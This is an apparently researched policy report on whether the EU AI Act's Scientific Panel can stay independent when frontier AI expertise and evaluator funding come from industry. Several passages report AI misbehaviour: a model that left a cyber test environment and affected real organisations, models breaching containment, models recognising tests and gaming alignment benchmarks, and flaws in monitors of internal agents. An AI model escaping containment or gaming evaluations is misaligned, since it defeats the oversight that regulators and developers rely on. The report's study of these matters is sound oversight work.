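# Independence of the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel When Frontier Expertise Sits in Industry

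## What the Scientific Panel does and what its members can decide

The Scientific Panel consists of up to 60 experts who advise the European Commission on enforcing the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of their work concerns the largest and most capable AI models, and they must be independent of the companies and other bodies that provide such models. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The Commission appointed the first 60 on 1 June 2026.

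### The law and the models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems with a particular use, such as ranking job applicants, and national authorities enforce most of those rules. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

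A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition covers public authorities and other bodies as well as companies, and applies whether or not users pay.

Some general-purpose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. A model that made it much easier to break into hospital networks would plausibly qualify, since every product built on it might pass the ability on.

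The Commission identifies these models first by how much computation went into training them. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and its number of users. The provider of a designated model must assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024) that the threshold was quickly going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. If they are right, the threshold will settle fewer cases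 over time, and more will depend on people who can judge what a model can do.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, so it is not a separate agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, restates that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems built on a model from the same company or another company in its group. It does not change the articles on the panel's tasks and alerts.

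AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's case for the law, which is that companies must examine and reduce the dangers of their AI or risk very large fines or a ban. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit behind this enforcement had only 36 people just before the Commission gained new powers over frontier models. The panel has more members than the unit has staff, but they have other jobs, mostly in universities.

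### From the Act to the first panel

Setting up the panel took 22 months. The Commission published draft rules in October 2024 and adopted the final ones on 7 March 2025 in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), or "the implementing regulation", which caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission opened its call for applications on 16 June 2025, and its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) sought all 60. Applications closed on 14 September 2025. The appointments followed eight and a half months later, and the Commission announced them in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel gained the power to issue alerts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page.

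The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day in June as the panel. Companies, civil society and academia sit on the forum as stakeholders. It gives AI companies a recognised place to argue their case, whereas the panel's members are not there to represent an interest.

### The panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the Act lists the tasks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* page gives the full text. Most of them concern general-purpose models.

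The panel's most forceful tool is the qualified alert, a warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, which may subject its provider to the heavier duties. The panel does not have to prove harm. An alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It may also include information that members gathered themselves.

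Members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request. They would apparently do so unpaid, because the implementing regulation grants fees to members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has asked for.

The panel also advises on whether a given model carries systemic risk and on how to classify models and systems more generally. For a provider whose model is a borderline case, this advice could matter as much as an alert, since the classification determines which duties apply.

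The panel also helps develop tools and methods for measuring what models can do, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Commission may appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must check whether the appointment would compromise any panel task the member is already working on.

The panel's remaining listed tasks support national authorities. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems on sale comply with the law, can ask for the panel's help through the AI Office. Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate. Member States may have to pay for this help, and since the July 2026 amendment their rate has been the same as the Commission's. The panel can also support cross-border investigations and assist the AI Office when the Commission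 reviews a disputed national measure against an AI system.

### Advice and decision

The panel advises the Commission, which makes the decisions. The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to close it or take measures. If it finds the alert incomplete, it can ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. The Commission can, among other measures, demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model and require changes. Article 90 provides that the Commission "may exercise" these powers, so even an alert backed by all 60 members does not oblige anyone to act against a company. Novelli and colleagues point out that the Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, without an alert, and that the provider can contest the result.

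In the panel's first months, its members helped the AI Office decide what to ask AI companies. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, members discussed incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

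The Commission also decides what happens next. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to follow up with the full range of enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The panel cannot take any of these steps itself.

### What a biased member could affect

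Advice can still shape a decision, particularly when the office receiving it is short of staff. How much influence one member has depends on how many members each step requires. The figures below assume that all 60 seats are filled.

| Step | Members needed | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (simple majority of members) | AI Office takes measures or closes the alert |
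| Ask the Commission to demand information from a provider | 20 (one third) must authorise the rapporteur | AI Office grants or refuses |
| Propose a hearing with stakeholders | 3 | Chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it |
| Recommend a Chair and Vice-Chair | 31 (simple majority of members) | Commission appoints |
| Carry out a task | Usually 1 rapporteur and 2 contributors | Commission chooses them, after consulting the Chair |

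A single vote rarely decides an outcome. For an alert, it does so only when exactly 30 of the other 59 members vote in favour. The required majority is of all members, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this for some decisions, because they can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

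A group of members with the same bias matters more. If ten members would never support an alert about a certain company, perhaps because they hope for its research grants, then 31 of the other 50, or 62 per cent, have to support it, whereas an unbiased panel needs just over half. If ten members are instead biased against the company and would support any alert about it, 21 of the other 50, or 42 per cent, are enough. A request for information is much harder to block, because 41 members would have to withhold their support.

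The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, has far more influence than a member who only votes. Rapporteurs can frame the question, choose the evidence and write the first draft. Only a rapporteur can submit a request for information, and only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents that a provider supplies in response. The other 57 members would have to rely on what those three tell them. The European Commission's implementing regulation sets no voting threshold for ordinary advice and leaves the procedure to the panel's own rules. Unless those rules call for a wider vote, three people may in practice write the panel's opinion, and one biased member would make up a third of that team.

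Bias in the choice of evaluation methods would probably be the hardest to notice, because decisions about which tests to run, or what score should cause concern, don't involve a named provider. An alert does, so anyone who knows a member's financial ties can check for a conflict. A biased choice of tests could still favour a company whose models do well on them, and would do so each time the AI Office used them.

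The Commission's final say is only a partial safeguard, because it protects better against a false alarm than against an alert that is never issued. The AI Office can read the reasons for an alert and close the case. But if members with ties to a provider talk their colleagues out of an alert, the AI Office may have nothing to review. Its own staff could find the same problem, although the Commission set up the panel partly because it needs outside expertise.

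The people best able to spot such problems often learned to do so while working at AI companies, or with funding or model access from them. A strict independence rule may exclude the people who know most about the models, but relaxing it may let the companies influence their supervisors.

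## Where the skill to evaluate frontier models sits and who pays for it

AI companies build nearly all of the most capable models and control most of the information needed to test them thoroughly. The skill to run the tests is more widespread. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators have examined models that the public cannot use, and have published results that reflected badly on the developers. But these outsiders often depend on access that a company can withdraw, and at least one of them gets more than a third of its income from employees of AI companies.

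### What an evaluation requires

Evaluators of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, try to find out what the model can do, how it behaves when nobody is checking, and whether the company's safeguards would catch it if it misbehaved. They can rarely do this with only a subscription to the public product.

Public versions of frontier models refuse many dangerous requests. If a tester asks a model to break into a network and it declines, the tester learns that the safeguards work but very little about whether the model could have done it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, avoided this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran without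 the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its generally released models, and with internet access on, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A customer using the public product could not have produced that result. The incident also showed that testers need the skill to keep a capable model inside its test environment, and AISI has since changed its practice on internet access.

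Other evidence stays inside a company unless the company shares it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their best internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies might start to operate outside human control. METR could also read the models' raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a problem, before it answers. That text can reveal, for instance, that a model behaved well because it had recognised a test.

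Testers face a serious difficulty when a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Training causes a related problem. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game those benchmarks. Someone who knows what went into the training has a much better chance of telling, but outsiders have to ask for that information, which an employee may be able to look up.

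Evaluating frontier models also takes staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes what METR needed to estimate how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. That is more than half a year of one person's work on a single question at one company. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people to cover every provider of a model with systemic risk.

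Cotra has a more basic objection to talk of "auditing" AI companies: nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. If Cotra is right, company staff lack a finished science too, and their advantage comes largely from what they have seen, such as failed training runs and incidents that never became public. This matters for the Scientific Panel because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information, which a company can disclose in an afternoon, but an outsider who lacks the skill to interpret it may need years to learn.

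### How concentrated the field is

The most common evidence that expertise sits in industry is a count of who builds the models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, to companies. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from academia alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. OpenAI made 19 that year, while Stanford, one of the two most productive universities, made 26 between 2014 and 2025.

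The research organisation Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, for reasons such as an advance on the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list does not cover every model. A useful but unspectacular university model may never appear on it. The count also measures who can afford to build a model, and testing one is different work with different costs.

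A shortage of chips keeps universities from building frontier models far more than it keeps them from testing them, because running a finished model through a few thousand test problems takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It attributes this growth to the largest cloud companies' data centres and to demand from frontier models. Nvidia's share of more than 60 per cent counts the chips it made, regardless of who uses them. Among notable models, those from industry took the most computation to train.

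*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a third-party summary of Stanford's survey, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024. It says the new PhDs took jobs in academia instead of industry, which it calls a notable reversal. If that describes only the additional graduates, companies may still hire most of each year's graduates. Two years of graduates would in any case change the overall balance slowly, and an academic job gives them no special access to unreleased models. The figures also cover North America, while most of the Scientific Panel is European.

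The decline in disclosure is probably more important than any of these numbers. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the survey. Skilled outsiders therefore know less about leading models than they did a few years ago.

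There is good evidence that people outside the AI companies have the skill to evaluate frontier models. Bot Mutiny reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. METR also used its own measurements to review Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It combined early results from unreleased tests with estimates of the model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The claim that frontier expertise sits in industry is therefore about half right. Companies dominate the building of models and the knowledge of what happened during development, but several of the people best at finding models'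 faults work elsewhere.

### Universities

Companies also fund academics at universities, the obvious place to look for independent experts. In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote to the Commission about the future panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent years and a great deal of money capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. It cites Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article on Google's payments to professors.

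Both works support the general worry that a sponsor can influence a field, but they predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show who pays for research on frontier models in 2026.

The letter also contains two claims that are hard to reconcile. It quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top US antitrust official, as saying that in many fields it is "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". One paragraph later, it assures the Commission that an excellent and impartial panel will not be difficult to find, because the Commission and Member States already fund the best academics. But a professor can hold an EU grant and a Google grant at the same time. If Kanter's description fits AI, filling 60 seats with experts who have no ties to industry would be harder than ICCL suggests.

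Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best people in AI often have contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Zenner does not see this as a problem as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), by contrast, borrows a maxim from David Michaels, a former US workplace-safety official, who holds that nobody can manage a conflict of interest and it has to be eliminated.

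Zenner's test offers little protection in ordinary tasks, which usually go to three people. A panel can be impartial on average and still assign a question about Google's models to a team where two members hope for another Google grant.

Under a red-teaming contract, a company pays for specific work on its own product, often with a duty of secrecy. A research grant usually leaves the professor free to publish, but it may pay the salaries of several doctoral students, and it runs out. The pressure comes when the grant is due for renewal, and it may affect which questions a laboratory studies more than the answers it publishes. Readers of the resulting papers would have trouble noticing this influence.

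### Government institutes

A government institute does not need company money. AISI's test of Mythos 5 suggests that such an institute can also obtain versions of models that customers never see and publish what goes wrong. AISI reported the incident on 4 August 2026 and published a further investigation on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's assessment.

Public funding frees an evaluator from one conflict of interest but not from others. In this case, AISI was investigating a failure that its own decision to allow internet access had contributed to, so it had a reason to blame the model, just as Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Accounts from two parties with opposite interests are more useful together than either is alone, but readers of most company evaluations get only one account.

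The AI Office, also publicly funded, can compel a company to open its files but may still need outside help to understand them. Most of the people who have done such work are at AISI, the companies or third-party evaluators.

### Third-party evaluators and their money

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They include METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Transluce. Zenner thinks an effective panel needs people from these groups because they have direct experience of uncovering what models can do and don't work for the companies that built them. These groups receive money and favours in several ways, each with different incentives.

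Direct payment is the plainest financial tie between a developer and its evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When announcing this, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and both sides know this. How much this matters depends on the fee's share of the evaluator's income. Accenture has thousands of other clients, whereas a small nonprofit might close if it lost a contract of the same size.

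Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet that standard while accepting a modest fee.

Free access is harder to classify. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks of work, but it did accept free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens resemble payment in that they save an evaluator money it would otherwise have to raise. However, they cannot cover salaries or rent, and they are worth little once the project ends. Access itself is worth more, because an evaluator whose reputation rests on seeing inside frontier companies has a strong reason to want the next invitation, even without payment. METR has acknowledged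 that its willingness to criticise a company's redactions could affect its future access.

Donations from AI developers' employees can create a tie that an organisation's list of corporate funders would not reveal. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the nonprofit received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts, and nothing directly from AI developers. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, though it permits them if it discloses the payment. It refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control.

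Anthropic employees who donate on these terms have no right to alter a finding. Still, few organisations could lose a third of their income without cutting staff, and the donors probably hold Anthropic shares, which could lose value after a damaging report. However, some employees may give to an evaluator because they worry about what their employer is building, and they would be unlikely to stop giving because the evaluator found a problem. The percentages don't show which kind of donor Transluce has, but they allow readers to raise the question. Under a policy of reporting only corporate funding, the figure would have been zero.

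Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations set by an association, the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company under test owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

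Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from the same relative who invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The story is a caricature, but the job offer has a real counterpart. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That is a reasonable way to handle the problem, but it depended on METR being willing to go further than the employment check Bak-Coleman describes.

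Evaluators and company staff also know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. The comparison sets a fair standard, but it is harder to apply in a field this small, where a rule against friendships could disqualify most of the people able to do the work.

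### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best-documented example of what an outsider can learn under a company's terms. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

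Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. They attributed that level mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. But they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

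For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version omits. Some of the omitted examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version, including a member of the Scientific Panel, would have overestimated the monitoring.

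METR published two further pieces on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about AI that does AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on the eleven weeks METR staff spent at the company. The terms and results differed considerably across the three pieces.

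| METR publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | Effect on the published text | METR's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback | Risk was probably low, but the report did not show it adequately |
| Automated research review, 5 November | Private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Could redact any non-public information | METR describes every redaction important to its conclusions | Risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
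| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Interviews and internal data gathered over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

The assessment for which METR saw the most was also the one from which Anthropic removed the most, so greater access did not mean that the public learned more of the evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep back confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but METR's readers cannot check whether it applies to the missing passages.

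The loss matters because METR's estimate depends on choices about method. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses put the figure anywhere from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR used the internal evidence to judge which figures to believe, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

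Anthropic promised better terms in an arrangement it announced on 15 October, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic gives up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

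These categories look much narrower than the right to redact any non-public information, which applied to the assessment METR published three weeks later. That may be because the research for that assessment began in August, before the announcement, so the next assessment will be a better test of the promise.

Before the new terms appeared, Gyges argued that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority has since gained some support. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it disclosed the change but could not insist on the check.

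The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker, since METR has repeatedly criticised the company in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. Yet in that review and both reviews of the August edition, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low and objected to the reasoning behind it. An honest evaluator would write this about a company whose models are fairly safe and whose arguments are poor, but so might an evaluator who wanted to be critical without risking its access. The two would differ only over a model they considered dangerous, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have not so far included one.

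### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence for governments and has no role in enforcing EU law. Its 40 experts first met in March 2026. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argued that the panel would be useful only if it could balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. It mainly meant independence from governments.

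The controversy that followed was about donors. On 25 September the British news outlet Byline Times published Nafeez Ahmed's investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026). It alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such an acknowledgement means that the dispute is no longer only about whether conflicts exist, but it does not establish that they changed anything the panel wrote.

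The seriousness of such a tie depends on how the donor supported the AI company and whether they still own part of it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so someone who donated in those years may never have owned any of it. An early investor in Anthropic did acquire shares, and may have kept them, sold them or given them to a foundation. If a foundation that still holds such shares pays a researcher's salary, the researcher's income comes partly from an organisation that gains when the company does well. If the donor has no remaining stake, the concern is more that the donor and the researchers they fund may agree about which risks deserve attention. Rules on financial interests can cover shareholdings but usually not this kind of agreement.

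The text of the UN panel's preliminary report fits ordinary committee drafting at least as well as it fits donor influence. Two months before the Byline Times investigation, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the report for defining AI without any reference to the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio attributes this definition to an apparent wish to seem neutral and traces its wording to earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU AI Act, though AI companies might well welcome it. The report also states that the main drivers of harm are decisions about design and deployment, a statement that people sympathetic to those companies would be unlikely to choose.

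The EU's panel could face the same allegation, because nonprofit evaluators and university researchers may receive money from foundations whose wealth comes from AI shares. A member paid this way might never have taken money from an AI company, so whether they count as independent depends on how far the AI Act's rule extends beyond the companies themselves.

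## The rule that members must be independent of AI providers

Nobody who works for an AI company may sit on the Scientific Panel, and a contract with one can also disqualify a member. The rule covers a very wide range of organisations, including small firms that have nothing to do with frontier models, but only a few kinds of ties to them. It does not mention shares, past jobs, or company money that reaches a member through a university or another employer. The Commission's first draft would have excluded far more people.

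### What the Act and the regulation require

Article 68(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires panel members to be able to demonstrate expertise in AI, "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models" (point (b)), and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. In a doubtful case, the candidate therefore has to show independence, which the Act does not define.

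Article 68(4) adds that members, once on the panel, must be impartial and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. These duties are separate from the independence requirement in point (b). An OpenAI employee would fail point (b) even if they judged OpenAI's models impartially. A professor with no ties to OpenAI would pass point (b), but would breach Article 68(4) if their dislike of the company made them judge it unfairly.

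In Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation, the European Commission repeats that members must be independent of any provider and specifies that, for the whole of their term, they may not be employed by a provider or be "in a contractual relationship" with one. The rule ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

When a member breaks the rule, the AI Office "may" take appropriate measures under Article 10(5). These include dismissal, but it is not automatic and the measures could be milder.

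### What the closing words mean

A member who pays for a ChatGPT subscription has a contract with OpenAI, an AI provider. The subscription is allowed if the rule's closing words limit the ban to contracts that could affect independence, but it breaks the rule if those words only explain why the ban exists.

The English text allows either reading. A comma before "which" normally signals an explanation, but here the clause is so far from "relationship" that the comma may only mark a pause.

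The regulation exists in 24 languages, and at least two versions differ on whether the ban on contracts is complete. The German text, the European Commission's *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2025/454 der Kommission* (2025), bans all employment and contracts, and its closing words, beginning with "da dies", or "since this", give the reason. The Polish text, also from the European Commission (2025), bans all employment but forbids a contractual relationship only if it is one "który mógłby wpływać", or "which could affect", the expert's independence.

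EU courts treat all language versions of a law as equally authentic. When versions differ, the courts look to the law's purpose and general scheme. According to the regulation's recitals, the purpose is to avoid conflicts of interest and ensure trust in the panel's work. An ordinary subscription doesn't create a conflict of interest or undermine that trust, and members who could not open an account with any AI company would struggle to evaluate models. The Polish reading is therefore probably right for contracts.

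The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), or "the 2025 call", leaves out the closing words. It also starts the ban earlier, so candidates may not be employed by a provider, or in a contractual relationship with one, when they apply or at any time during the term. Read literally, this wording made the ChatGPT subscriber ineligible, which the Commission almost certainly did not intend.

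The regulation lets the Commission set selection criteria in the call, so the call could be stricter about who joins the panel. But the call could not amend the regulation, and a sitting member accused of a breach could rely on the rule's closing words. People who learned of the rule second-hand may never have seen those words. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* and the summary of the call by MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, both quoted the rule without them. As a result, some people with harmless contracts may have decided not to apply.

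The call's dates also leave a gap, because the ban covers the moment of application and the term but not the eight and a half months or more between them. A candidate could have done paid work for a company in that time if the contract ended before the appointments in June 2026, although they would have had to add it to their declaration of interests.

### Who counts as a provider

The ban covers far more than the companies the panel mainly deals with. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's definitions as they have stood since July 2026. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A firm that sells software for predicting when lifts will need repair can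 therefore be a provider, as OpenAI is.

An organisation can be a provider without selling anything, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A hospital that commissions a tool for reading scans and runs it under its own name is therefore a provider.

This creates a problem for universities, many of which now run a chatbot for staff and students under their own name. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, as well as research and testing before a release, but neither exemption covers a chatbot that answers questions about enrolment. Under a literal reading, every professor at such a university is an employee of a provider, so the panel could not include most of them.

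The European Commission says most of the members it appointed work in academia, so it evidently does not read the rule this way. It could justify this by applying the closing words to employment as well as to contracts. The result would be sensible, because a job at a university with an enrolment chatbot is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement of Anthropic's models. But this reading has the weakest basis in the wording, since neither the German nor the Polish text supports it.

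The definition also misses some organisations that matter. A company becomes a provider only when it places a model or system on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. A start-up training its first frontier model is not a provider if it has not yet released or used anything in the EU, so one of its researchers could apparently sit on the panel until the launch.

### How the Commission narrowed its draft

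The Commission published its draft on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The final rules entered into force on 30 March 2025.

ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the draft's two main provisions on independence. Under Article 10(2), experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider. Article 3(3)(a) lists "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria.

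ICCL welcomed both but wanted the Commission to go further and state that a candidate whose declaration shows a conflict is ineligible. It also pointed out that Recital 6 contradicted the selection criterion. Under the recital, the people assigning tasks were to take possible conflicts of interest into account, but members selected under the criterion would have none. ICCL asked the Commission to amend the recital. The Commission instead resolved the contradiction by dropping the selection criterion and keeping the recital's reference to possible conflicts.

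Other responses had little to do with the ban. In its *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, asked the Commission to publish declarations of interests within two weeks and to list the technical skills the panel needed. It argued that places should stay open to experts from outside Europe because advanced expertise on AI risks is scarce worldwide, but it proposed no change to the ban on interests.

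In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), the European policy committee of the ACM, a professional society for computing, asked the Commission to define the panel's work before fixing its size and to look beyond technical skills. It also wanted the limit of three experts per country to take account of skills that exist only in certain regions. The comments did not mention independence.

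Of the responses, *Feedback of ACT* (2024), from the small app developers' trade association ACT | The App Association, came closest to requesting looser rules. It called for experts from all levels of industry, especially small and medium-sized firms. It did not discuss the ban on interests, but many such experts would have had an interest in a provider, if only in their own firm.

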